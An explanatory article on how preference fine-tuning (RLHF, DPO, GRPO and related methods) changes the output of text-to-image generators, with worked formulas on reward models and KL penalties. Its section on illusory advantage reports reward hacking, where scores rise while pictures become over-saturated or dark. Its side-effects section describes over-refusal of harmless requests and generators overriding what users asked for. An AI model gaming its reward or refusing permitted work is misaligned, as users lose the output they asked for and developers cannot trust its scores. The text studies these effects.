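# How fine-tuning on human preferences changes what image generators produce

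## How does an image generator learn from human preferences?

A text-to-image generator is a computer program that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. It uses a neural network that developers train on a very large collection of captioned images. In a second round of training, called preference fine-tuning, many developers have people compare the network's pictures and then adjust it to produce more of the kind people chose. The best-known form of preference fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came to image models from language models, where developers had used it to make chat systems follow instructions. People generally rate the pictures higher after this training, but it can also change which pictures the network tends to produce, sometimes in ways nobody asked for.

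### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow models, two closely related designs that start from random noise and turn it into an image in small steps. Developers teach the network to do this by running the process backwards. They take a real image, mix it with noise, and train the network to tell the two apart. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, which documents a generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, write the mixture as

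x(t) = (1 − t) · image + t · noise

where t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (nothing but noise). The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt, and predicts the difference between the noise and the image. Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, until the squared error of that prediction is small. Older diffusion models predict the noise itself, but the procedure is otherwise much the same.

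To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise at t = 1. It takes the network's prediction, moves a small step towards the image, and repeats until t = 0. The Qwen team used 40 steps when it generated pictures for preference training. The noisiest steps, which come first, settle the overall structure and layout. In *ImageReward* (2023), Xu, Liu and colleagues scored the network's guess at the final picture at different points in a 40-step run. Every guess scored badly up to step 15, and the researchers generally couldn't tell from the scores which runs would end well until about step 30.

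Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time. If a generator is given the prompt "a photo of a doctor" a thousand times, some of the doctors will be women and some men, some will stand in a ward and others sit at a desk, and most will probably smile. The output distribution is the probability that the generator produces each possible image for a given prompt. There are too many possible images to list these probabilities, but the share of images with a particular feature can be estimated by counting. If 380 of the thousand pictures show a woman, the generator draws women for this prompt about 38 per cent of the time, give or take three percentage points.

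In the simplest way of running such a model, the starting noise completely determines the final image for a given prompt. Fine-tuning changes how the model maps noise to images, so the same noise produces a different doctor. This mapping determines everything the prompt leaves open, such as age, sex, expression and lighting, so short prompts are useful for testing. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital" among its prompts that specify no demographic attribute.

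### From comparisons to a score

The first stage of training teaches the generator to produce images like the captioned ones it was trained on. A low prediction error does not mean people will like the results. The *ImageReward* paper lists common problems: wrong numbers of objects, distorted or duplicated limbs, styles most people find unattractive, and harmful content. No formula measures how much a person likes a picture, but people can compare two pictures and say which is better.

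Developers collect prompts, generate several images for each, ask people to compare them, and train a second network to predict their answers. This network, called the reward model, scores an image given its prompt. To train the reward model ImageReward, researchers selected 10,000 varied prompts written by real users, with four to nine images for each. Hired annotators rated every image on how well it matched the prompt, its technical quality and its harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine images contains up to 36 pairwise comparisons. After two months of work, the researchers had 136,892 comparisons covering 8,878 prompts.

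The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Let d be the score of image A minus the score of image B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

If one picture of a doctor scores 1.2 and another scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73 per cent probability that a person will pick the first. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. For each comparison, training applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the image the person chose. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked the first picture and 1.31 if they picked the second. Over many thousands of comparisons, training settles on the scores that give the lowest total penalty.

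The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The score also combines every reason a person might have had for a choice. An annotator may have picked the first doctor because the picture was sharper or because the doctor was younger, and the recorded choice is the same either way.

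Some developers have moved from comparisons to ratings. For Qwen, Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons between pairs of images and another on ratings from 1 to 5, then tuned a generator with each. They adopted ratings because they judged that these led to finer texture and fewer flaws, though they present sample images as evidence, not measured rates. A reward model trained on ratings returns an average weighted by probability. For example, if it gives a 60 per cent probability to a rating of 4 and 40 per cent to a rating of 5, the score is 4.4.

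In the last step, developers start from the base model, which is the generator before preference fine-tuning, and adjust its weights so that high-scoring pictures become more probable. Some algorithms learn directly from the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, a survey by Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025), shows that the main algorithms share a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from the base model's.

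### Whose preferences?

Three public collections of comparisons, all from 2023, underlie much of the research. The best-known reward models come from them.

| Dataset | Who judged | Where the prompts came from | What made the images | Comparisons | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Users of a free web application | The same users | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, variants of Stable Diffusion XL | 968,965 collected, 583,747 used for training | PickScore |
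| ImageRewardDB | Annotators hired through a data-labelling company | DiffusionDB, an archive of users' prompts and the resulting images | Stable Diffusion (images from the same archive) | 136,892 | ImageReward |
| HPDv2 | 57 contractors | DiffusionDB prompts that ChatGPT had rewritten, and captions of photographs | Nine generators, plus real photographs | 798,090 | HPS v2 |

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected preferences from people who wrote their own prompts and judged pictures they wanted themselves. The researchers recruited these users through social media, blocked harmful content with a list of phrases, and banned anyone who generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable images. The application showed two images, the user picked one or declared a tie, and a new image replaced the loser. By the time of the paper, 6,394 people had taken part. Such volunteers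 are hard to describe as a group, and their interests were uneven, so Kirstain and colleagues gave frequent prompts less weight when training PickScore. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, calculated that prompts repeated more than 50 times make up 4.7 per cent of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic but account for 34.9 per cent of the examples.

For their own dataset, HPDv2, Wu and colleagues chose paid workers about whom they could publish figures. Of the 57, 32 were women, 37 were between 25 and 35, and none had special training in art. In the training data one person ranked each group of four images, so a single opinion supplied six comparisons. (The paper's abstract speaks of 433,760 pairs of images, but its group sizes add up to 433,760 single images.)

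People often disagree on these judgements. ImageReward's annotators agreed with one another on 65.3 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50, and its reward model matched people's choices on 65.1 per cent of test comparisons. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.0 per cent for the researchers' friends and colleagues, who had not written the prompts. Random guessing scored 56.8 per cent because the measure gave partial credit for ties. In HPDv2, people agreed 93.1 per cent of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 65.2 per cent of the time when comparing images from two versions of Stable Diffusion.

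People agree when one picture is plainly worse, but taste decides more of the close cases, which are now the usual ones. The Qwen annotators were told to judge the match with the prompt first, then structural distortion, then texture, then beauty. Xu and colleagues note that good generators mostly pass the first two tests, so the choice commonly comes down to texture and aesthetic appeal. As generators improve, preference data therefore reflects obvious errors less and looks more.

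A single score also hides disagreement. If 60 per cent of people like a glossy portrait and 40 per cent prefer a plain one, a reward model that fits these choices ranks the glossy portrait higher for everyone. In *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026) object that PickScore and similar models use one global scoring function, as if everybody shared one set of preferences. But Pick-a-Pic records which anonymous user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses those records to fit separate rewards for the 631 most active users.

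This work and *FestDPO* (2026), which uses a later release of Pick-a-Pic with 851,293 pairs, both appeared in autumn 2026. Choices people made in 2023 among pictures from that period's generators still shape current research.

### Other uses of reward models

Reward models also work outside fine-tuning, and each of these uses can let human preferences into a system by another route.

Developers use human preferences to filter training data. Wu and colleagues point out that an aesthetic predictor, trained on human ratings of pictures, helped to clean the data for Stable Diffusion. A base model therefore usually reflects some human taste already. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), ByteDance's report on a Chinese-English generator, describes further training on images that automatic quality models and people had selected for their beauty, followed by preference training. According to the report, fine-tuning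 on artistic pictures made the model follow prompts less well. Comparing the final model with a version from before that fine-tuning would wrongly attribute this damage to preference training.

A reward model can also be used to score several finished pictures so that the program shows the user only the highest-scoring one. Kirstain and colleagues generated pictures with varied starting noise and wording around the prompt, then used PickScore to choose among them. Human raters preferred these selections to the generator's ordinary output in 71.4 per cent of comparisons. This method leaves the generator's weights unchanged, but users would see a different range of pictures. Noise optimisation also leaves the weights unchanged, and adjusts the starting noise of a single picture until its score rises.

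Researchers also use reward models to rank generators. ImageReward's average scores put six generators in the same order that its authors had chosen by eye, while a popular measure of how well an image matches its text agreed less closely (a rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 is perfect). This was a small test, with only six generators and the authors as judges. Developers also learn little from a higher score if they trained the generator to raise that score.

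### Which released models use this training

The Seedream report describes in full how ByteDance used preference fine-tuning in a working product. The company assembled a million prompts and trained three reward models, for prompt match, aesthetics and legible text inside the image. In each round, the developers tuned the generator, had people annotate the new pictures, and trained a new reward model that took account of the bad cases before tuning again. Seedream also uses a language model to rewrite short prompts in more detail, and the developers trained this rewriter on preferences too, using pairs of better and worse images.

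The Qwen report includes a public before-and-after comparison, which is less common. On a site where visitors vote between anonymous pictures from competing models, Qwen-Image-2.0's rating rose from 1115 to 1193 after reinforcement learning. These are Elo ratings, which come from chess and express the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. On the usual chess scale, a 78-point lead means the tuned model's picture would beat the base model's in about 61 per cent of direct comparisons. One of the reward models used in this training scores portraits, and its annotators judged facial attractiveness, among other things.

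Some image generators learn from human judgement less directly. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) tuned its image model by reinforcement learning without human annotation, using a heuristic to sort real images and the model's own output into better and worse. *Lens* (2026) describes post-training, the work after initial training, as an important stage for text-to-image models, and scores pictures against explicit written criteria. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) shows that video developers have taken up the same methods.

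Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 14 well-known generators in *The Alignment Illusion*. They list five with reported RLHF (Qwen-Image, Seedream 4.0, HunyuanImage 3.0, Z-Image Turbo and LongCat-Image) and four where its use is unclear (Google's Imagen 4 and Gemini 3 Pro Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2). An outsider who notices a strange pattern in pictures from those four cannot confidently attribute it to preference fine-tuning, because the training images, a prompt rewriter or a selection step could each produce it too.

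### Four possible side effects

Fine-tuning on human preferences can make a generator's images less varied. A thousand pictures of doctors may all show the same bright corridor, the same angle and the same smile. Researchers call a sharp loss of variety "diversity collapse".

Skew is a change in how often some attribute appears when the prompt does not ask for it. If the base model draws women in 38 per cent of its pictures of doctors and the tuned model does so in 20 per cent, tuning has skewed the output towards men. Skew and loss of variety can occur separately. For example, a tuned model might still draw women in 38 per cent of the pictures but draw the same woman each time.

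An override happens when the user asks for something and the generator replaces it with something people generally rate higher. For example, a user asks for an exhausted doctor with bad skin under ugly strip lighting, and the generator returns a rested, handsome one in soft daylight. Kirstain and colleagues saw a possible source of this in their own reward model, which sometimes scored the more attractive picture above the one that followed the prompt.

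Over-refusal means declining to make a picture for a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a medical teacher might ask for a doctor stitching a bleeding wound, and the system might treat the request as violent. Some of this caution can come from preference data, since ImageReward's annotators marked harmlessness along with quality. But a refusal may also come from a safety filter outside the generator, which leaves the generator's own output distribution unchanged.

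## Which training methods are used, and how does each change the model?

Developers use four main families of methods to adjust an image generator's weights to human preferences. Policy gradients use a reward model, which gives each picture a score, and make the denoising steps behind high-scoring pictures more probable. Reward backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the score and adjusts the weights to raise it. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains on comparisons between pairs of images. Group-relative methods score several pictures made for the same prompt against each other. The first three families date from 2023, while group-relative methods for image generators arrived in 2025 and account for much of the new research.

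### Policy gradients

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which treats generating an image as a series of decisions. At each step, the diffusion model uses the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image to choose a slightly cleaner image. The reward model scores only the finished image.

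DDPO needs a sampler that adds a little fresh noise at every step. The network's prediction sets the centre of a bell curve, and the program draws the next image at random from that curve. Because the curve has a known formula, the program can calculate exactly how probable each move was. It has no such formula for the probability of a whole picture. Training tries to raise the average score, and it changes the weights in the direction

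average of [ score × sum over all steps of the gradient of log p(next image | current image, prompt) ]

The gradient of log p is the change in the weights that would make a move more probable. Each path to a picture therefore becomes more probable in proportion to the picture's score. In practice, developers usually subtract the average score from each picture's score first. If one picture of a doctor scores 1.2 and another 0.2, the average is 0.7, so training makes the moves behind the first picture more probable and those behind the second less probable.

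The score applies to the whole picture, and so does the update. If the higher-scoring picture of a doctor happened to include a window, the update makes windows slightly more probable too. Over thousands of pictures such accidents mostly cancel out, but features that regularly accompany high scores become more probable, whether or not anyone meant to reward them.

A policy gradient needs only a numerical score for each image, so almost any measure can serve as the reward. Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make pictures that compress into small files, and the tuned model dropped backgrounds and smoothed what was left. When they rewarded large files instead, the model added fine noise and sharp edges. They also used an aesthetic predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings, and the model went from natural-looking images to artistic drawings.

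In another experiment, Black and colleagues rewarded the model only for matching the prompt. Each prompt described one of 45 animals doing one of three activities, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". A second model, LLaVA, described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. After training, the pictures followed the prompts much better, but nearly all of them also became more cartoon-like, although the prompts didn't ask for this. The researchers suggest that animals doing household tasks may appear mostly as cartoons in the original training images, or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily, but they didn't test which explanation was right.

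The effects also spread to prompts outside the training set, including "a capybara washing dishes" and "a duck taking an exam". A side effect of training on one set of prompts can therefore appear on others that the developers never checked.

Before DDPO, researchers had tried the simpler approach of generating a fixed batch of images with the base model, then training the model on that batch with more weight on high-scoring images. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *DPOK* that this only teaches the model to imitate the better part of its own earlier output, and that it often made colours too strong. Their method, like DDPO, generates new images from the current model in every round, so the model's output distribution can move well beyond what the base model normally produces. But the model can also fit the reward model too closely and lose skills it already had. To counter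 this, Fan and colleagues added a KL penalty, summed over the denoising steps. Black and colleagues left the problem for later work.

### Reward backpropagation

When a person picks one of two pictures, the choice doesn't show which pixels to change. A reward model can provide that information because it is a neural network, so calculus gives the effect of each pixel on its score. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, likewise describes a neural network as a differentiable substitute for human preference, which isn't differentiable itself.

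Reward backpropagation carries the calculation further back, through the denoising steps and into the generator's weights. The objective is again the average score:

maximise the average of r(sample(weights, prompt, noise), prompt)

where "sample" is the whole denoising run and r is the reward model. The program makes a picture, scores it, calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the score, and changes the weights accordingly.

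In the ImageReward paper, Xu and colleagues introduced an early version called ReFL. *Hyper-SD* (2024) describes its steps. The program denoises up to a step chosen at random from a set range, predicts the final image from there, and scores that prediction. Training then maximises the score. The range has to fall late in the denoising process, when the scores become informative.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) presents DRaFT, a method that finishes the picture before scoring it. DRaFT can follow the reward's gradient back through all 50 denoising steps or only the last few. Using all 50 sometimes made the gradients grow out of control, and using only the final step gave the best reward for the computing time. A refined version of the final-step method raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

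In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) reached a different answer about how many steps to follow the gradient through, using a method called AlignProp. They also found that following it through every step failed, with the model producing the same image whatever the prompt within two passes through the training data. They got the best results with human raters when they chose the number of steps at random, from 0 to 50. In their tests, the early steps mostly affected what the picture showed and the later ones fine detail, so they argue that following the gradient through only the last few steps may fail to change content. Clark and colleagues had judged their versions by reward and the amount of computation they needed, so both findings can hold.

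Memory was the main practical obstacle. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that a naive version would need about a terabyte of graphics memory. They cut this to 15 gigabytes by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, and by training about 800,000 added weights instead of the model's 800 million. Clark and colleagues also used added weights. Scaling these weights down produces a model part-way between the base model and the fully tuned one.

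A policy gradient reinforces pictures that the generator has drawn, whereas backpropagation follows the reward model's slope towards pictures the generator may never have drawn, including ones that score well because of a flaw in the reward model. Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to make adversarial examples, images designed to fool a classifier. When they trained on aesthetic scores, the images improved at first and later became very similar to one another. Using an aesthetic predictor, PickScore or HPS v2 as the reward led to quite different images on the same 45 animal prompts, and HPS v2 generally gave more colourful and less photographic ones.

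### Direct preference optimisation

Diffusion-DPO, from late 2023, adapts a method developed for language models. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but takes the scores from the generator itself, so it needs no separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, a picture's score determines how much the ideal tuned model would raise or lower the picture's probability. This relation also works in reverse, so the change in probability can serve as the score.

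The probability of a finished picture is too hard to calculate, so Diffusion-DPO uses the prediction error from ordinary training in its place. The procedure for each pair is as follows:

1. Take an image that someone preferred and the image they rejected, and add the same amount of noise to both.
2. Ask the network in training and a frozen copy of the base model to predict the noise in each.
3. For each image, subtract the tuned network's squared error from the base model's. A positive result means that tuning has made the network better at reconstructing that image.
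4. Subtract the rejected image's result from the preferred image's, and multiply by a constant k. This gives d in the Bradley-Terry formula.
5. Change the weights to reduce the penalty, −log(1 / (1 + exp(−d))).

Suppose the base model's error is 0.1000 on both images. After some training, the error is 0.0995 on the preferred image and 0.1005 on the rejected one, so the results in step 3 are 0.0005 and −0.0005. If k is 1,000, then d is 1, the formula gives the person's choice a probability of 73 per cent, and the penalty is 0.31.

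The penalty depends only on the difference between the two results, so it also falls if the network gets worse at both images, as long as it gets worse faster at the rejected one. Training can therefore lower the penalty while the model drifts away from pictures that people liked.

Two related methods change parts of this procedure. Like DDPO, D3PO treats each denoising step as a decision, and it applies the comparison to those individual steps. MaPO drops the frozen copy of the base model, which saves memory but means that training no longer directly compares the model with its starting point.

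Training without a reward model prevents the generator from exploiting such a model's errors. The generator still picks up the annotators' tastes and any quirks in the selection of images they compared. The image pairs usually come from a fixed dataset, often Pick-a-Pic, so nobody judges the images the model produces during training. If it starts producing an odd feature partway through, the data contain no judgments to correct it. Research on these methods continues, for example with FestDPO in 2026.

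### Group-relative methods

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also came from work on language models, and Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO brought it to image generators in 2025. It is a policy gradient method that generates a group of pictures for each prompt and compares each picture's score with the group's average. Many earlier reinforcement learning methods instead trained an extra network to estimate the expected score for a prompt.

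Each picture's advantage says how far it stands above or below the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If four pictures of a doctor score 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283, the mean is 0.2815 and the standard deviation is about 0.00112. The lowest score is 0.0015 below the mean, so its advantage is −0.0015 / 0.00112, or about −1.34. The others get about −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then makes each denoising step that produced a picture more likely if the picture's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

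Flow models posed a difficulty, because they normally add no randomness after the starting noise, and a policy gradient needs random moves. Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at each step, together with a correction to the predicted move that in theory keeps the overall range of pictures the same. The update for a single step is

new image = old image + (predicted move + correction) × step size + fresh noise

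A KL penalty and clipping both limit how much training changes the model. Clipping removes the incentive to change the probability of any move by more than a set fraction in one update. If that fraction is 20 per cent, the training objective gives no more credit for making a successful move 30 per cent more probable than for making it 20 per cent more probable.

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that Flow-GRPO raised accuracy on GenEval from 63 to 95 per cent, and accuracy at drawing requested text from 59 to 92 per cent. GenEval tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right number, colour and position. A program can check both kinds of accuracy. Results are more mixed for taste, which is harder to check.

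In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare Stable Diffusion 3 with a version tuned on PickScore using Flow-GRPO. The raters found the tuned model's pictures more attractive but lower in image quality. When the model was instead rewarded for rendering text correctly, its pictures matched their prompts better but looked worse.

Mao and colleagues responded by retraining the reward model during the run. Whenever the generator's pictures scored higher on average than a set of reference images, they trained the reward model to tell the two apart, with the references as the good examples. The references came from Qwen-Image, another generator reportedly trained with RLHF, so a model tuned this way may pick up human preferences indirectly, from the look of Qwen-Image's pictures.

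Standard Flow-GRPO also gives every step of a run the same advantage, although early and late steps affect the picture differently. Newer variants try to credit steps more precisely. DenseGRPO predicts the final picture after each step and credits the step with the change in score. TreeGRPO splits a run into branches at chosen points and compares the pictures at their ends, which made training 2.4 times faster.

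Paper counts give some idea of current practice. Liang and colleagues counted 13 papers on reinforcement learning for visual generation in 2019 and 2020, and 77 in the first half of 2025. Liu and colleagues put the research that followed Flow-GRPO at more than 200 papers since mid-2025, covering video, speech and 3D models as well as images. Research papers are an imperfect guide to products, and a developer that reports using RLHF could mean any of several algorithms described here.

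### The illusory advantage

Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, which keeps updates steady, but it also removes information about how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.28, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31 are ten times as far apart as those in the example above, yet they give the same advantages: −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

The lost information can be important, because GRPO updates the model as strongly for a slight preference as for a clear one. Suppose a gap of 0.01 in these scores corresponds to a difference of 1 in the Bradley-Terry formula. A person would then prefer the best picture to the worst 57 per cent of the time in the narrow group, which is close to chance, and 95 per cent of the time in the wide group.

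Reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar pictures of the same prompt. Because the strength of the update is proportional to 1 divided by the standard deviation of these scores, a tiny standard deviation magnifies small differences between them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this the "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. If the reward model slightly favours strong colours, for example, that bias can decide the order of otherwise equal pictures and be strongly reinforced by the update.

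In one experiment, researchers trained FLUX.1-dev, an openly available generator, with Flow-GRPO and two reward models. With HPS v2, the score kept rising, but after about 160 training steps the pictures deteriorated badly and became heavily over-saturated. With UnifiedReward, a newer reward model, the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark. Both are cases of reward hacking, in which the score rises without any improvement that people would recognise.

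Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with comparisons. A model picks the better picture in every pair from the group. Each picture's reward is its win rate, the share of the others it beats. The advantage formula stays the same. With eight pictures per prompt there are 28 pairs, and computing rewards took 7 seconds per training step, up from 3.

The problem in the worked example persists with win rates. If the comparison model ranks four pictures cleanly, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the formula again gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Win rates change the result when scores are unevenly spaced. Scores of 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.350 give advantages of −0.61, −0.58, −0.54 and 1.73, so the outlier dominates the update, while win rates would treat the four as evenly spaced. Win rates also help when comparisons contradict each other. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A,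 all three have the same win rate and get an advantage of zero.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on their own benchmark, UniGenBench, and several other measures. UniGenBench checks whether pictures contain specific things the prompt asked for. Higher scores are better in every column.

| How they trained FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference fine-tuning | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
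| HPS v2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Pref-GRPO (direct comparisons) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

Pref-GRPO scores best on every measure. It still scored 67.92 on UniGenBench when the researchers reversed 10 per cent of the comparisons at random. The last three rows are the most informative because they separate two changes. Converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates added 0.70 points on UniGenBench, and switching to a model built for comparing pairs added another 5.14. Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the key to stable training, and their sample images do show less darkening after the conversion alone. However, most of the benchmark gain came with the new comparison model.

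The HPS v2 row shows that training on this reward model made the pictures over-saturated and worse at following prompts, yet PickScore and ImageReward both rated them above the base model's. Neither was used in the training, so they should have served as independent checks. Reward models trained on similar human choices apparently share some weaknesses.

The evidence for Pref-GRPO also comes from automatic judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, graded the UniGenBench pictures. In a check on 400 items, its grades matched those of the majority of five human annotators 83 per cent of the time. That makes it a reasonable judge of whether a requested object is present, but the check didn't test whether it can predict which pictures people prefer.

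### Noise optimisation

*Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) separates methods that tune the generator's weights from methods, such as noise optimisation, that adjust part of the input for each new picture.

Noise optimisation uses the same calculus as reward backpropagation and stops at a different place. The program draws random noise, makes a picture and scores it. It then calculates how a small change in each value of the noise would affect the score, adjusts the noise and makes the picture again. After some number of rounds it keeps the result. The objective is

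maximise r(sample(weights, prompt, noise), prompt) by changing only the noise

Clark and colleagues describe an early method of this kind, DOODL, which needs no training. They note that its main drawback is having to repeat the whole optimisation for every prompt. ReNO (reward-based noise optimisation) requires less computation because it uses generators that produce a picture in a single step, so the gradient passes through only that step. It usually combines several reward models into one score.

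Researchers can use the method to test quickly which features a reward model scores highly. They can raise a portrait's score and compare the result with the original. If the faces in a hundred portraits become younger as their scores rise, the reward model probably gives higher scores to younger faces, at least among pictures that this generator can make.

A generator fine-tuned on the same reward model would not necessarily draw younger people. Noise optimisation works on one picture at a time and can use whatever raises that picture's score. Fine-tuning must find a single set of weights for all prompts, and it may gain most of its reward from sharper texture or stronger colours while leaving ages almost unchanged. A KL penalty, clipping and stopping training early can each further limit how much the model changes.

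Fine-tuning can also have a larger effect than noise optimisation suggests. Noise optimisation keeps the weights fixed, so it can only search among pictures that the generator already makes from some noise. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the model can produce pictures that were practically impossible to get before. As the capybara and duck examples showed, a change learned on some prompts can also carry over to others. To find out what a fine-tuned model does, researchers have to generate pictures with it and compare them with the base model's.

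## Why would a small preference become a large skew?

Preference fine-tuning can turn a slight majority taste into nearly uniform output, even when the reward model measures that taste correctly. This happens because most of these methods train the image generator to maximize its average score minus a KL penalty, which grows as the generator's output distribution moves away from the original model's. The balance between the score and the penalty determines what a fully trained model produces.

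### The objective and its solution

For one prompt, let b(x) be the probability that the base model produces image x, p(x) the tuned model's probability, and r(x) the score. The objective is

maximise [ sum of p(x) · r(x) ] − β · [ sum of p(x) · log(p(x) / b(x)) ]

where both sums run over all possible images. The first bracket is the average score. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, which is zero when the two models match and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price of moving away.

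At the best p, shifting a sliver of probability from one image to another can't improve the objective. Raising p(x) slightly changes the objective at the rate r(x) − β · log(p(x) / b(x)) − β, so this rate must be the same for every image. Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = b(x) · exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each image keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same solution for language models and notes that the objective is strictly concave, meaning that it has a single peak, so no other solution exists.

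Nobody can calculate Z for real images, but it cancels out when one compares two of them:

p(A) / p(B) = [ b(A) / b(B) ] × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues use this ratio to study language and chemical models in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025). With a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, and a score difference of 0.1, the higher-scoring of two outputs becomes 2.6 × 10^43 times as likely as the other, even if the base model produced both equally often.

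With a very large β, the exponential factor is close to 1, and the tuned model barely differs from the base model. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the single highest-scoring image, if there is one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this limit for image generators in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (a Dirac delta is a distribution with all its probability at one point). At any β above zero, every image the base model can produce keeps some probability, but with a factor of 10^43, some of those probabilities are too small to matter in practice.

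The solution depends on r(x) divided by β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A value of β can be interpreted only if the scale of the scores is known. When GRPO divides scores by a very small standard deviation, it enlarges the differences between them, which weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward.

### A 55 per cent preference

Suppose raters compare pictures of a smiling doctor (type A) with pictures of a serious one (type B) and choose the smiling doctor 55 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a score gap of log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. If all pictures of the same type have the same score, the ratio above applies to the two types as a whole.

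With β at 1, the multiplier is exp(0.20), or 1.22, so a base model that draws smiling and unsmiling doctors equally often will draw smiling ones 55 per cent of the time after training. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is exp(2.0), or 7.4, and the share rises to 88 per cent. The table gives the share of smiling doctors after training from three different base models.

| β | Base model 20% smiling | Base model 50% smiling | Base model 80% smiling |
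|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 55% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 98% | more than 99% |

The middle column shows a mild majority preference becoming nearly uniform output. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, with no penalty at all, even a preference of 51 to 49 is enough for the model to give only the majority's answer.

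The KL penalty doesn't prevent this because it is limited even when the model drops a type altogether. If the base model draws smiling and unsmiling doctors equally often, drawing only smiling ones gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69. At a β of 0.05 the penalty is 0.035, while the average score rises by 0.10. The benefit to people is small. Raters comparing a picture from the 98 per cent model with one from the even base model would prefer the tuned model's picture only about 52 per cent of the time, since half the pairs would show the same type.

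The right-hand column shows how a KL penalty preserves an existing skew. If 80 per cent of the base model's doctors are smiling, dropping the serious ones incurs a penalty of only 0.22 times β, because the model starts closer to that result. If raters had no preference, the multiplier would be 1 and the share would stay at 80 per cent whatever the value of β. Xiao and colleagues show that, even with a perfect reward model, the output matches people's preferences only when β is 1 and the base model is evenly split.

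If 20 per cent of the doctors a base model produces are smiling, the base model favours serious doctors while the raters favour smiling ones. After fine-tuning, most doctors are still serious if β is above about 0.145, and most are smiling if it is below that. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β as a knob for choosing between common outputs with lower scores and rare outputs with higher ones.

In another experiment, a small language model was trained to produce a 1 or a 2, with the same reward for either. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the base model had favoured. According to the formula, the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s should have survived. Unless the base model almost never produced a 2, the training process must have caused some narrowing that the formula doesn't predict.

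The doctor example also gave all pictures of a type the same score. When scores vary within a type, a low β favours the type with the highest-scoring individual pictures, which may not be the type people usually prefer. Suppose the scores in each type follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for serious doctors and 0.2 for smiling ones, and smiling doctors still score 0.20 higher on average. Raters would still choose the smiling doctor about 55 per cent of the time. But at a β of 0.1, the tuned model would draw smiling doctors in only 38 per cent of its pictures.

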